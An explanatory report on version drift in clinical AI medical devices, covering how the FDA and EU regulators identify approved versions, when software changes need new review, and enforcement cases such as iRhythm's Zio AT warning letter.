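# Keeping a deployed clinical AI identical to the version regulators approved

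## What a regulator approves and what counts as the same version

Software that uses artificial intelligence to help diagnose or treat patients counts as a medical device in most countries. The manufacturer generally has to submit evidence to a regulator, or to a body acting for one, before selling it. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The evidence covers one version of the product. Hospitals then use the product for years. In that time the manufacturer fixes faults, retrains the model and adapts the software to new scanners, and hospital staff replace servers and change settings. The *approved version* is the exact configuration that the regulator reviewed. Here "approved" also covers clearance, authorisation and certification, unless the difference matters. The *deployed version* is the configuration running on patients' data at a given site and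 time. *Version drift* is a difference between the two that is not due to an authorised change.

The FDA (2026) cleared Rapid Vessel Occlusion (Rapid VO), a stroke tool from the Colorado company iSchemaView, on 13 July. The software analyzes CT angiograms of the head (scans that use an injected dye to show the arteries) and alerts a specialist when it finds a likely blockage in a large artery. A clinician still has to read the scan and make the diagnosis. In the company's test on 282 scans, the software flagged 108 of the 113 with a blockage (95.6% sensitivity) and raised no alert on 153 of the 169 without one (90.5% specificity).

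Suppose a hospital installs Rapid VO that month and is still using it in July 2028. By then iSchemaView may have changed how the software reads image files, retrained the model for a new make of scanner, and rewritten some code to run faster. The FDA has already agreed to these kinds of changes, on conditions, through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of later changes that it authorises together with the device. Updates are installed by hand, so the hospital may have missed one, and its IT department may have moved the software to a new machine. Whether the hospital is still running the version the FDA cleared depends on what the clearance covers and what counts as the same version.

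### How a device reaches the market

US law sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), AI devices have mostly fallen into Class II, and most of those reach the market by the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The intended use must be the same, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The two products can still differ considerably. In March, the FDA (2026) cleared Annalise Enterprise, another stroke tool, with a competitor's product as the predicate. The two have different models and look for different signs of stroke. In separate tests, the predicate caught 63.5% of positive cases and Annalise caught between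 78.1% and 89.2%, depending on the setting. Substantial equivalence therefore does not settle whether a product is still the same as its own earlier version.

The De Novo route is for new types of device that carry low or moderate risk and have no predicate. ContaCT, a stroke tool from Viz.ai, took this route in February 2018, according to a copy of the FDA record on the website of Innolitics, a software consultancy. The FDA said at the time that its decision also created a new classification, so later triage software with the same intended use could use the 510(k) route. Rapid VO and Annalise Enterprise both came in through 510(k).

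Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for Class III devices. With no predicate to rely on, the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Strictly, only this route ends in an "approval"; the FDA "clears" a 510(k) and "grants" a De Novo request. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports median review times of 134 days for 510(k), 264 for De Novo and 349 for PMA, though the PMA figure is based on four devices.

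No central agency approves clinical AI devices in the European Union. The main law is the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, and the AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI without replacing it (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026, *AEGIS*). For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer engages a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that a member state has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, examines technical documentation and issues a certificate. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. For moderate-risk classes, the notified body may examine the documentation for only a sample of a manufacturer's devices. The approved version of a European product can therefore be a configuration in the manufacturer's files that the notified body never examined in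 detail.

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA, and 1,230 are in radiology. The count uses the list's 4 September update, which includes decisions only up to 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, because staff find devices mainly by looking for AI terms in published summaries. Each entry records a decision, so one product can have several entries. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that the seven entries for devices meant only for children covered five technologies, because two of the entries were modifications of an existing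 device. The list does not show how many of these products hospitals are using, or in which version.

### The parts that produce an output

The model is only one part of a clinical AI product. A change to any of at least six parts can alter what the clinician sees.

The *weights* are the numbers that the model learned in training. The software reads them from a file and uses them to compute its outputs. Annalise Enterprise uses a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, trained on more than 200,000 CT studies.

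*Preprocessing* prepares the scan for the model. One CT examination usually yields several series of images, and the software has to choose the right one, put the slices in order and bring them to the size and brightness range that the model expects. In Annalise a separate model makes the choice of series. If that model picks badly, the main model computes a result from the wrong images with its weights intact. The PCCP for Rapid VO has a whole category for changes to preprocessing that leave the weights alone. The geometry of the images may matter a good deal for this product: it caught all 70 blockages on slices between 0.625 and 0.8 mm thick, but 21 of 25 on thinner ones. (Twenty-five is not many.)

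The *decision threshold* turns the model's score into an alert or no alert. ContaCT had a single fixed threshold, according to the summary that Innolitics copies. Annalise has ten operating points, five for thin slices and five for thick ones. On thin slices, the first point has a sensitivity of 89.2% and a specificity of 84.1%, and the fifth has 84.5% and 93.1%. Moving from the first to the fifth means about 47 more missed strokes per 1,000 patients who have the relevant kind, and about 90 fewer false alarms per 1,000 patients who don't. The FDA cleared all ten points, so two hospitals can both run the approved version of Annalise and get noticeably different alerts.

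The *runtime library* is general-purpose software, such as PyTorch or ONNX Runtime, that carries out the model's arithmetic, and the *hardware* is the processor it runs on. Both can affect the model's score because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A neural network adds up millions of numbers, and different libraries and processors add them in different orders. The score then differs in its last digits, which can change the result only for the rare scan that scores almost exactly at the threshold.

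The *user interface* comes last. In 2022 Viz.ai took ContaCT, by then called Viz LVO, back to the FDA. The algorithm, server architecture and method of selecting images were unchanged from the 2018 device, according to FDA documents copied by Innolitics. Viz.ai had changed the statement of what the tool is for, which now named the arteries it examines, and the mobile application, which now displayed the algorithm's limitations. It submitted software tests but no new performance data, and the FDA cleared the device in 22 days. The change was still worth reviewing, because a specialist who knows that the tool examines only certain arteries has reason to put less trust in the absence of an alert.

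### Locked models and models that keep learning

A *locked* model is one whose weights change only when the manufacturer releases a new version. Afdideh and colleagues report that marketed AI devices are generally locked, and the FDA documents for Viz LVO describe its algorithm as locked. A continually learning model adjusts its weights as it works, for example each time a radiologist confirms or rejects an alert. Two hospitals that start with the same file would have different models within weeks, and neither would be the one the regulator tested. Zapotoczny and colleagues identify this divergence as a particular difficulty in regulating AI. The Congressional Research Service traces the difficulty to US device law, under which the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged.

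Most real products fall between these two cases. The model is locked, but the manufacturer occasionally retrains it and ships the result as a new locked release. Under its PCCP, iSchemaView may retrain Rapid VO to add new scanners, or on more data if sensitivity or specificity drifts by more than 10%. Each retraining produces a different model, even when the patient population hasn't changed. Afdideh and colleagues retrained a sepsis prediction model five times, adding more data from the same hospital each time, and tested every version on the same 4,067 patients. Sensitivity improved from 72.3% for the original model to between 74.2% and 75.3% for the retrained versions.

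"Locked" means only that a model's weights are fixed. A manufacturer can still change the preprocessing around the model, and a hospital can move it to another processor.

### Four senses of "the same"

People who say that a hospital runs "the same version" may mean any of four things:

- **Same files:** every installed file is identical, bit for bit, to the one in the approved version. An engineer can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file that changes if any bit of the file changes.
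- **Same running system:** those files are the ones the computer has loaded, with the same settings, runtime library and hardware.
- **Same outputs:** given the same scan, the deployed version returns what the approved version returned.
- **Same accuracy:** among the patients it actually serves, the software catches as large a share of strokes, and raises false alarms as rarely, as it did in the test that the regulator reviewed.

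A server can hold the approved files while still running a different version. If an engineer copies the approved release onto the server but forgets to restart the service, the old version stays in memory and keeps reading scans until somebody restarts it.

A system identical to the approved version can still produce different outputs from the same scan. Some graphics processors split a long sum among many small units and add the partial results in whatever order they arrive. That order may vary between runs, and rounding can then change the total slightly. If the threshold for flagging a patient is 0.5, a scan that scores 0.5000001 on the first run and 0.4999999 on the second is flagged only the first time. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the system.

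A deployed AI can give the same output as the approved version on every scan and still become less accurate if the scans change. This is an example of data drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that alters performance while the software stays the same. In iSchemaView's test, Rapid VO correctly raised no alert on 130 of 139 blockage-free scans from GE machines (93.5%), but on only 12 of 16 from Toshiba machines (75.0%). Sixteen scans are too few to establish a real difference, and the confidence interval for Toshiba runs from 50.5% to 89.8%. If the difference is real, though, a hospital that replaced its GE scanner with a Toshiba one would see false alarms rise from about 6 to 25 in every 100 patients without a blockage.

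Software can also give the same results after its files change, and the Rapid VO clearance relies on this. For changes that only make the software faster, the PCCP requires "identical case-level classification results" compared with the previous authorised version. Only the final yes or no for each case has to match, so the underlying scores may change. The permitted methods include pruning, which removes weights that contribute little, and quantisation, which stores or computes numbers with fewer digits. iSchemaView says none of the changes in this category alter the weights, which is hard to reconcile with the usual engineering meaning of pruning. A pruned model's files would differ from those of the authorised version, but the model could still pass the test that the FDA agreed to.

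For retrained models, the clearance sets a standard for accuracy. The cleared version's results for each subgroup of patients and scanners in the 2026 test form the "authorized performance baseline", and a retrained version has to come close enough to them. It does not have to agree with the cleared version on every scan. The cleared version missed 5 of the 113 blockages in the test, and a retrained version that also missed 5 would have the same sensitivity even if it missed them in different patients.

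Accuracy of this kind also doesn't directly measure patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. For nearly all the others, there is no record of how patients fared with the approved version, so later versions can't be compared with it on patient outcomes.

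## How the approved version is recorded and identified

To check whether a hospital runs the approved version, someone needs an exact description of that version and access to the hospital's server. A version number can appear in at least six records. The manufacturer writes five of them, and those five mostly describe the software as it left the company.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can see it | Does anyone compare it with the running software? |
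|---|---|---|---|
| Submission to the regulator | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, regulator | No; reviewers mostly work from documents and test results |
| Public summary | Manufacturer (the FDA publishes it) | Anyone | No |
| Design and configuration files | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, inspectors | The manufacturer, when it tests a release |
| Release record | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, inspectors | The manufacturer, at release and sometimes at installation |
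| Label | Manufacturer | Users; anyone can look up part of it | Users can, but the labelling rules don't require it |
| Hospital inventory | Hospital | Hospital staff | Only if the hospital decides to |

The first two records identify the version by name at best. The FDA's public entry for one breast-cancer tool names the device as "Transpara (2.1.0)", and the entry for the stroke tool ContaCT, as copied in Innolitics' *ContaCT*, has no version number. The manufacturer chose the number 2.1.0, and if it gave two builds that number, the public entry would fit either. In the EU, most AI software has no public summary because the law requires one only for implants and devices in the highest-risk class.

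### The manufacturer's files

The manufacturer keeps the detailed description of a version in its own files. In the United States, a new quality system rule has governed these files since 2 February 2026. To match other regulators' requirements, the FDA replaced most of its earlier text with ISO 13485, an international standard for how device companies manage design, production and complaints. *Requirements for a quality management system*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), applies the standard's chapter on design and development to makers of all Class II and Class III devices, and of Class I devices automated with software. If a company breaks the rule, its device counts as "adulterated" and the FDA can act against both the device and the people responsible.

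ISO 13485 requires the company to keep a medical device file and a design file. The first contains the product's specifications and the procedures for making it, and the second includes the history of design changes. The company has to review, verify and approve each design change before putting it into effect. It also keeps a record of each batch made and approved for distribution. Software has no production line, so a "batch" is in practice a numbered release.

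The standard covers syringes as well as software and contains little about tracking files. For that, companies usually follow IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software. The US rule doesn't require IEC 62304, but the FDA recognises it, so a manufacturer can cite it in a submission. IEC 62304 specifies which documents must exist but leaves companies to decide how they work, according to Med Device Online's *Navigating The New Era Of Design Controls For SaMDs*.

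Part of IEC 62304 covers configuration management, which means tracking which versions of which parts make up a product. The company gives an identifier to every part it controls, including software bought or downloaded from others. For each release, it lists the parts and their versions. Nobody may change a part without an approved request, and the company must verify each change and keep the history. Before release, it also documents how it built the software and archives the result. For release 3.2.1 of an imaging product, the list might show weights file 14, preprocessing 3.0, ONNX Runtime 1.17 and a threshold of 0.62.

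IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, doesn't mention model weights. A careful company will treat the weights file as a controlled part, but a company that regards it as data and lists only program code could replace the whole model without changing anything on the list.

If these files are in order, they identify the approved version far better than any public source does. FDA inspectors and Europe's notified bodies can read them. Med Device Online reports that under the new rule, FDA inspectors can also examine internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which used to be exempt from routine inspection. But they inspect the manufacturer, and the software runs elsewhere. ISO 13485 covers the hospital at one point, installation. If a device needs installing, the manufacturer must set criteria for a correct installation and keep a record of the check. The standard doesn't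 require anyone to repeat that check when the hospital later moves the software to a new server.

### The label and its two-part identifier

A unique device identifier (UDI) is a code that the manufacturer puts on the label. Its first part, the device identifier, names the company and the "version or model". The second part, the production identifier, includes details such as a serial number or expiry date.

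eCFR's *Unique Device Identification* (2013) defines the "version or model" in the first part of the UDI as all devices whose specifications, performance, size and composition fall "within limits set by the labeler", who is usually the manufacturer. The software version instead goes in the second part, because US rules count it as a kind of lot or batch. According to FDA's *Unique Device Identification System* (2021), software that customers download must include its version number in that part. All stand-alone software must also show its UDI on screen, at start-up or through a menu command such as "About".

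The public US database contains only the first part. For the second, companies report which types of detail appear on the label, but not their values. AccessGUDID's *Viz LVO (00811852030172)* (2020), the official record for an old release of ContaCT under its later name, marks one of five types as present. A person would have needed access to the software to read the value.

US law requires a new device identifier when a change results in a new version or model. The manufacturer defines what counts as a version, so it largely decides when a new identifier is needed. Viz.ai at first registered releases separately. Copies of US records on a third-party site show version 1.1 in beudamed's *Viz LVO* (2018), versions 1.3 and 1.6 in beudamed's two *Viz LVO* (2019) entries, and version 1.10 in beudamed's *Viz LVO* (2020). In a later record, beudamed's *Viz LVO* (2022), the version field contains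 only "Viz LVO Software", and version 1.16 appears only in the free-text description.

The tool therefore had at least four numbered releases between the FDA's 2018 decision and its 2022 clearance. The algorithm stayed the same throughout, so the releases presumably changed other parts of the tool, though the UDI records don't show which.

The EU gives companies less discretion. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), software needs a new first part of its identifier after any modification that changes its original performance, its safety or intended use, or its interpretation of data. The regulation's examples include new or modified algorithms, a new operating platform and a new user interface. Bug fixes, security patches and efficiency improvements normally change only the second part.

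The examples don't include retraining. A retrained model that performs differently clearly needs a new first part. If it performs the same, the answer depends on whether new weights count as a "modified algorithm", which the regulation doesn't define.

The EU also has a broader code, the Basic UDI-DI, above these two parts. It connects software with the same intended purpose, risk class and essential design, according to *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software* (2018), non-binding guidance from MDCG, a committee of member-state representatives. European certificates refer to this code, so the code on a valid certificate can fit several versions of a product.

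EUDAMED, the EU's central device database, became partly compulsory on 28 May 2026. Manufacturers must now register a new device before they sell the first unit, according to the Irish regulator's *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (HPRA, 2026). The deadline for devices already on the market was 28 November, and older certificates are not due until 28 May 2027. The four compulsory modules cover companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance, the last for authorities only. The module for incident reports was still under development when the law firm Osborne Clarke reviewed the Commission's decision, so companies had to report incidents through national systems. EUDAMED therefore does not yet link a registered version to its incident reports.

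### What the hospital records

US rules on the UDI impose duties on manufacturers. The EU regulation requires hospitals to store the UDIs of the highest-risk implants and lets member states decide whether to require this for most other devices. A hospital's inventory may therefore list an AI product by name and server but not by version, so the entry can stay the same through several updates.

The manufacturer sometimes knows more than the hospital. eCFR's *Control of records* requires it to record any UDI, the date and the work done when it services a device, and any UDI when it investigates a complaint. These records describe an installation only on the day someone worked on it or complained about it, so they won't show that the hospital restored an old backup the following week.

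A version number stored with each result would be more useful, since a hospital could then find out which model had analysed a particular scan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) interprets the Act's article on logging as covering model versions, inputs, outputs and the times at which users overrode the system, but the article itself requires automatic recording of "events" and doesn't mention model versions. The logging requirement does not yet apply to medical devices.

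### Component lists and signed updates

US law requires makers of "cyber devices" to include a software bill of materials, a list of the product's software components, in their submissions to the FDA. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines cyber devices as those that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Many AI devices will meet this definition, according to the Congressional Research Service. Makers must also plan how they will find and fix security flaws after sale, and release patches. These requirements apply to submissions made since 29 March 2023, so they did not apply to Viz LVO's 2022 clearance.

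The statute requires the list to include "commercial, open-source, and off-the-shelf software components". PyTorch or ONNX Runtime would count, so the FDA should learn which runtime library a product used when the company submitted it. It is less clear whether model weights count, because the section doesn't mention them. A downloaded model might count as an open-source component, but weights the company trained itself don't fit any of the three categories well. Manufacturers can list weights voluntarily, and formats for AI component lists with hashes already exist.

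Section 524B doesn't expressly require authenticated updates either. It requires "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure. FDA guidance recommends that a device install an update only after checking the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that doesn't follow it has to satisfy reviewers some other way. If the signed package includes the weights, the signature protects them as well as the code. It proves that the update came from the manufacturer and wasn't altered in transit, but not that the FDA authorised it, since a company can also sign an unauthorised change.

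### Tracing one product

Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, helps doctors read mammograms by marking suspicious areas and scoring each exam for the likelihood of cancer. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists it as "Transpara (2.1.0)" in entry K241831. The FDA cleared it on 25 November 2024, after 153 days and without a predetermined change control plan, according to a copy of the agency's data on the website 510k Database.

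The public material also includes test results for that version. Innolitics' *Transpara (2.1.0)* reports that, in a test on 10,207 exams, the software had an AUC of 0.960 for standard digital mammograms and 0.955 for tomosynthesis, a kind of layered X-ray. An AUC of 0.960 means that, 96% of the time, the software scores a randomly chosen exam with cancer higher than a randomly chosen exam without it.

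Up to this point the version is exact, but the US identifier record that ScreenPoint published three days after the clearance, AccessGUDID's *Transpara (08720387058051)* (2024), lists it as "2.Y.Z". The letters presumably stand for any number, so one identifier can cover every release in the 2 series. The US rule permits this if ScreenPoint has set its limits that widely. The full version number should then be in the second part of the UDI, which the public database doesn't hold.

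Five Transpara identifiers illustrate how uneven the entries are:

| Identifier (last four digits) | US record first published | Version in the US record | Version elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0117 | March 2020 | 1.x.y | 1.6.0 in EUDAMED |
| 0131 | July 2021 | 1.7.y | 1.7.0 and 1.7.1 in EUDAMED |
| 8013 | March 2023 | 1.7.2 | 1.7.2 in the linked FDA clearance |
| 8044 | December 2023 | 2.Y.Z | Transpara Density 1.0.0 in the linked FDA clearance |
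| 8051 | November 2024 | 2.Y.Z | 2.1.0 in the linked FDA clearance |

For the two oldest identifiers, Europe's database gives software versions more precisely than the US one. For one identifier, the copy of the EUDAMED record in beudamed's *Transpara* lists 1.6.0, while the US copy in beudamed's *Transpara* (2020) lists "1.x.y". For the other, the European copy in beudamed's *Transpara* lists two releases, while the US copy in beudamed's *Transpara* (2021) lists "1.7.y". That pattern would also fit 1.7.2, which the FDA (2022) cleared in August of that year and which has its own identifier in AccessGUDID's *Transpara (08720387058013)* (2023).

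In the fourth row, AccessGUDID's *Transpara (08720387058044)* (2023) describes the cancer-detection software, but it links to the FDA clearance for "Transpara Density 1.0.0" (K232096), which is in a different product category. Either the description or the link seems to be wrong, and the public records don't show which.

An outsider can therefore learn from these records when the FDA cleared Transpara 2.1.0 and on what test results, but not which 2.x release ScreenPoint ships today, how it differs from 2.1.0, or which release a particular hospital uses. The 2024 clearance had no change plan, so a later release under it would have needed either a new clearance or a decision by the company, kept in its own files, that the changes didn't require one.

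A visit to the hospital might not establish whether it is running the approved version either. ScreenPoint offered Transpara 1.7.0 as a virtual machine (a self-contained software computer that runs on the hospital's hardware), with a service interface for changing its configuration, according to FDA documents copied by Innolitics. Doctors saw the results in other companies' viewing software, so a radiologist may never see a Transpara screen with a version number. An engineer could presumably look up the number through the service interface, but it wouldn't show whether somebody had changed a setting.

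## When a software change needs a new review

Before a manufacturer ships an update, it has to decide whether a regulator must review the change first. In the United States, one rule governs that decision for devices that reached the market through 510(k) or De Novo. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the company must submit a new 510(k) if it is about to make either of these changes:

- one that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for example in its design
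- a "major change or modification in the intended use of the device"

The company may not distribute the changed device until the FDA clears it. The rule doesn't define "significantly" or "major", and the FDA has acknowledged that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret these words differently. Because of the word "could", a company may need a new 510(k) even if its own tests find no problem. A change that makes the model much more accurate also needs review.

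### The FDA's questions

The FDA's 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change*, explains how to apply the rule to software. It isn't binding, and none of its examples involves retraining a model. The FDA still listed it as final in June 2026.

The company first considers why it is making the change. If it wants to improve safety or effectiveness significantly, for instance by reducing a known risk, it probably needs a new 510(k). Otherwise it works through four questions:

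1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or device? If so, the company records its reasoning and can release the update.
2. Does the change only bring the software back to the specification of the most recently cleared device? If so, a record is usually enough here too.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or require a new or modified safeguard against such harm? If so, the company probably needs a new 510(k).
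4. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications that are directly tied to the intended use? If so, it probably needs a new 510(k).

If none of the four questions leads to a new 510(k), the company still has to consider how much of the software it is rewriting. A complete rewrite of the core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the claimed performance stays the same. The company then tests the change and goes through the questions again if a result is unexpected. Good test results don't remove the need for a 510(k) if the company's answers have already shown that one is required.

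Question 3 is the hardest to apply. Suppose the maker of a stroke tool rewrites the code that chooses which series of images to analyse. A wrong choice could lead to a missed stroke, which is serious harm. If the cleared version already detects and rejects unsuitable series, the company can treat the risk as controlled and go on to question 4. The company can't easily argue that the error would be rare, because software faults are systematic. The same conditions produce the same failure each time, and the usual statistical methods can't estimate how likely these faults are. If the company can't estimate the overall probability of harm, the FDA advises it to judge the risk by severity alone.

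The company must compare each update with the most recently cleared device, not with the previous release. It should assess changes separately and together, so it can't avoid a 510(k) by splitting a large change into small ones.

### Four changes

A security patch is usually the simplest case. If it only fixes a vulnerability in the network code, the company can stop at question 1. But the fix may come as a new release of a third-party library. If that library carries out the model's arithmetic, the update could slightly change the scores, and the company can't answer yes to question 1 until it has checked them. The FDA calls a change of library an "infrastructure" change and advises companies to consider how complex it is. If the new library gives the same results on the company's test scans, a record will probably be enough.

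A retrained model is more likely to need review. If the company retrained it to make the tool markedly better, that purpose alone calls for a new 510(k). If not, the company will probably have to address question 4. In the FDA's closest example, the maker of an intensive-care alarm system for dangerous heart rhythms enhances the detection algorithm, which changes its sensitivity and specificity, and the FDA says a new 510(k) is needed. Retraining a stroke model can change the same two figures, but the guidance sets no numerical threshold for a "significant" change. The sepsis model that Afdideh and colleagues retrained gained two to three percentage points of sensitivity, and manufacturers could reasonably disagree about whether that calls for review.

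A company might also try to use question 2 when it retrains a model that has become less accurate because the patients have changed. It could argue that returning the model to its accuracy at clearance only restores the specification. That argument looks weak, though the guidance doesn't expressly exclude it. The FDA's examples all correct faults in the code, where the software had never done what its specification required. A model facing new patients still computes exactly what it did at clearance, until retraining changes its weights.

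The FDA gives two examples of changing a threshold, both about a surgical robot that stops when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. In both, the maker adjusts the threshold to reduce unnecessary stops. In one example, the change also lets the tip of the instrument move further before the robot stops. The maker's analysis found the wider limit safe, but the change still needs a new 510(k) because the old limit was a safeguard in the cleared device. In the other, the maker calculates the movement more accurately and keeps the same limit, so question 3 doesn't call for a 510(k).

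In a stroke tool, the alert threshold directly affects how many strokes the software misses, so a new threshold will often need review under question 4. The maker of Annalise Enterprise would have to go through the questions to add an eleventh operating point to the ten that the FDA cleared.

Whether support for a new scanner needs a new review depends on what the clearance covers and how different the images are. In one FDA example, the maker of a patient monitor adapts its software to a revised blood-oxygen sensor that sends the same data but reports a new version number, and the maker only has to record the change. A new make of CT scanner, however, may produce images on which the model performs less well, which raises question 4. If the FDA cleared the software only for certain equipment, accepting other equipment may also change the software's intended use. The company then has to consult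 *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the FDA's companion document on device changes in general. iSchemaView has less to decide for Rapid VO, because its PCCP already covers retraining for new scanners.

### Letters to file

If the company decides that it doesn't need a new 510(k), it records its analysis in a memo and keeps it on file. People in the industry call this memo a "letter to file", although the company doesn't send it to anyone. Viz.ai presumably wrote memos like this for at least some of its numbered releases between its FDA decisions of 2018 and 2022.

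The rule doesn't require the company to send the memo to the FDA, publish it or show it to hospitals, so outsiders normally can't read it. FDA inspectors can ask for it during inspections. The FDA may also learn of the change if the company later submits a 510(k) for something else, which should describe earlier changes to anything the original 510(k) covered. Occasionally the evidence comes from another company. According to Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026), the FDA used information from its inspection of an importer to accuse BMC Medical of significantly modifying the breathing devices it supplied without new clearances. The FDA doesn't appear to have inspected BMC itself.

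If the company correctly decided that the change didn't need a new review, the law allows the change and it doesn't count as version drift. If the company was wrong, every hospital that installs the update is running software that has drifted from the approved version. The hospital would see the same new version number in both cases.

### Premarket approval

The few AI devices with premarket approval are subject to a stricter rule, 21 CFR 814.39. The company must submit a supplement and wait for approval before it makes a change "affecting the safety or effectiveness of the device". This wording doesn't include "significantly", so changes with smaller effects can require review.

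The company still makes the first judgement about whether a change needs a supplement. If it decides that one isn't needed, it must report the change to the FDA in its next periodic report, usually once a year. The FDA therefore receives a list of these changes without inspecting the company, whereas it receives no such list for 510(k) devices. The FDA has amended both rules to exempt changes that follow an authorised PCCP.

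### The two European tests

European manufacturers of medical AI will eventually have to apply two tests to the same update, one from the Medical Devices Regulation and one from the AI Act.

Under the Medical Devices Regulation, makers of the highest-risk devices need their notified body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety and performance or its conditions of use. Makers of moderate-risk software must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to their quality system or range of devices. Their contract with the notified body largely determines which changes to an individual product they must report.

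People in the field usually call a change that needs a new assessment "significant", but Khan and Saeed point out that the official guidance on that term covers only devices with certificates from before the current regulation. Those devices may stay on sale for a transitional period, provided their design and intended purpose don't change significantly. A company with a newer certificate can apply the guidance by analogy, but its notified body doesn't have to agree.

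The AI Act has its own term, "substantial modification", defined in Article 3(23). A change qualifies if the provider (here, the device manufacturer) did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the provider sells no further copies and existing users keep the system. If a hospital substantially modifies the system, for example by retraining the model on its own patients' data, Article 25 gives it the obligations of a provider.

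The two tests can give different results because the Act's requirements cover training data, logging and human oversight as well as accuracy. Suppose a company retrains a model on a dataset with very few older patients and its overall accuracy stays the same. The notified body might see no effect on performance, yet the change could be a substantial modification because the training data no longer meet the Act's standard. The AI Act would not require a new assessment for a retraining that the company planned and documented from the start, but the Medical Devices Regulation has no such exemption yet, so the notified body might still have to review the result.

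Khan and Saeed propose treating any retraining as a substantial modification if it changes clinically relevant performance figures in the technical documentation. They would have companies run both assessments together. They offer this as their own interpretation because harmonised standards don't exist yet. The test would also apply to improvements and, as worded, even to small ones. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) report in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment already lead many manufacturers to keep a model fixed after sale. A strict test could therefore keep hospitals on the approved version for longer, even after it has become less accurate on their patients.

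In July 2026, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Freyer and colleagues, it delays the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices until August 2028. Until then, manufacturers mainly have to apply the medical device test. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law gives equivalent protection, and the Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

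However, the new regulation kept the two tests separate. The Commission had proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. Parliament and the member states rejected the proposal in July, but it could return in the reform of device law now under negotiation. A manufacturer planning a 2029 update therefore doesn't yet know which AI Act requirements the update could breach.

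### Enforcement

When the FDA finds that a company should have submitted a 510(k) for a change, it can send a warning letter. The changed device is legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and if the company doesn't correct the problem, the FDA can seek seizure, an injunction or fines.

The best-known case about a detection algorithm concerns the Zio AT, a patch from the California company iRhythm that records a patient's heartbeat and reports possible rhythm disorders to a monitoring centre. In September 2019, iRhythm adjusted an algorithm "based on available data" to improve its performance. The company stated in its summary that nothing in the change would significantly affect any clinical outcome. After an inspection in the summer of 2022, the FDA rejected that conclusion in its warning letter of 25 May 2023, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474* (2023).

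The FDA reasoned that a change to the algorithm could make the device miss or misidentify rhythm disorders, and that patients could go without treatment as a result. iRhythm had changed a performance specification and needed clinical data from patients to show that performance had not declined. Under the companion guidance, those two facts together require a new 510(k). The FDA objected that iRhythm had not explained why the change *could not* have a significant effect, which puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The FDA cited no evidence that the changed algorithm was less accurate.

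Besides the algorithm, the FDA's letter objected to hardware and firmware changes, and to marketing the device for high-risk patients when it was cleared for people outside critical care. It mentioned two deaths, but in connection with complaints about a limit on how much data the patch could send.

iRhythm reportedly disagreed at first. MedTech Dive quoted investment analysts who had spoken to its management and said that the company considered a letter to file appropriate. It later submitted two new 510(k)s, which the FDA cleared in October 2024, according to Innolitics' *A note too far* (2026). That was 17 months after the warning letter and five years after the algorithm change.

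The public can't tell exactly what iRhythm changed, because the FDA blacked out the algorithm's name and the type of event as confidential. Innolitics thinks the company probably adjusted a threshold rather than retraining a model, but acknowledges that the redactions leave some doubt.

Two later letters show that the FDA applies the same rule to safety fixes and to apparently minor features. *ICU Medical MARCS-CMS 702535* (April 2025) concerns software updates for two infusion pumps. ICU Medical had distributed the updates to correct faults behind a recall in the most serious category. Its assessment of one update identified new or significantly modified risks and changes to safeguards. Its own procedure called for a 510(k) in that situation, but the company only recorded the change in its files. ICU Medical also added a statement to the label that the FDA had not reviewed the software,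 but the FDA wrote that this statement was "not sufficient".

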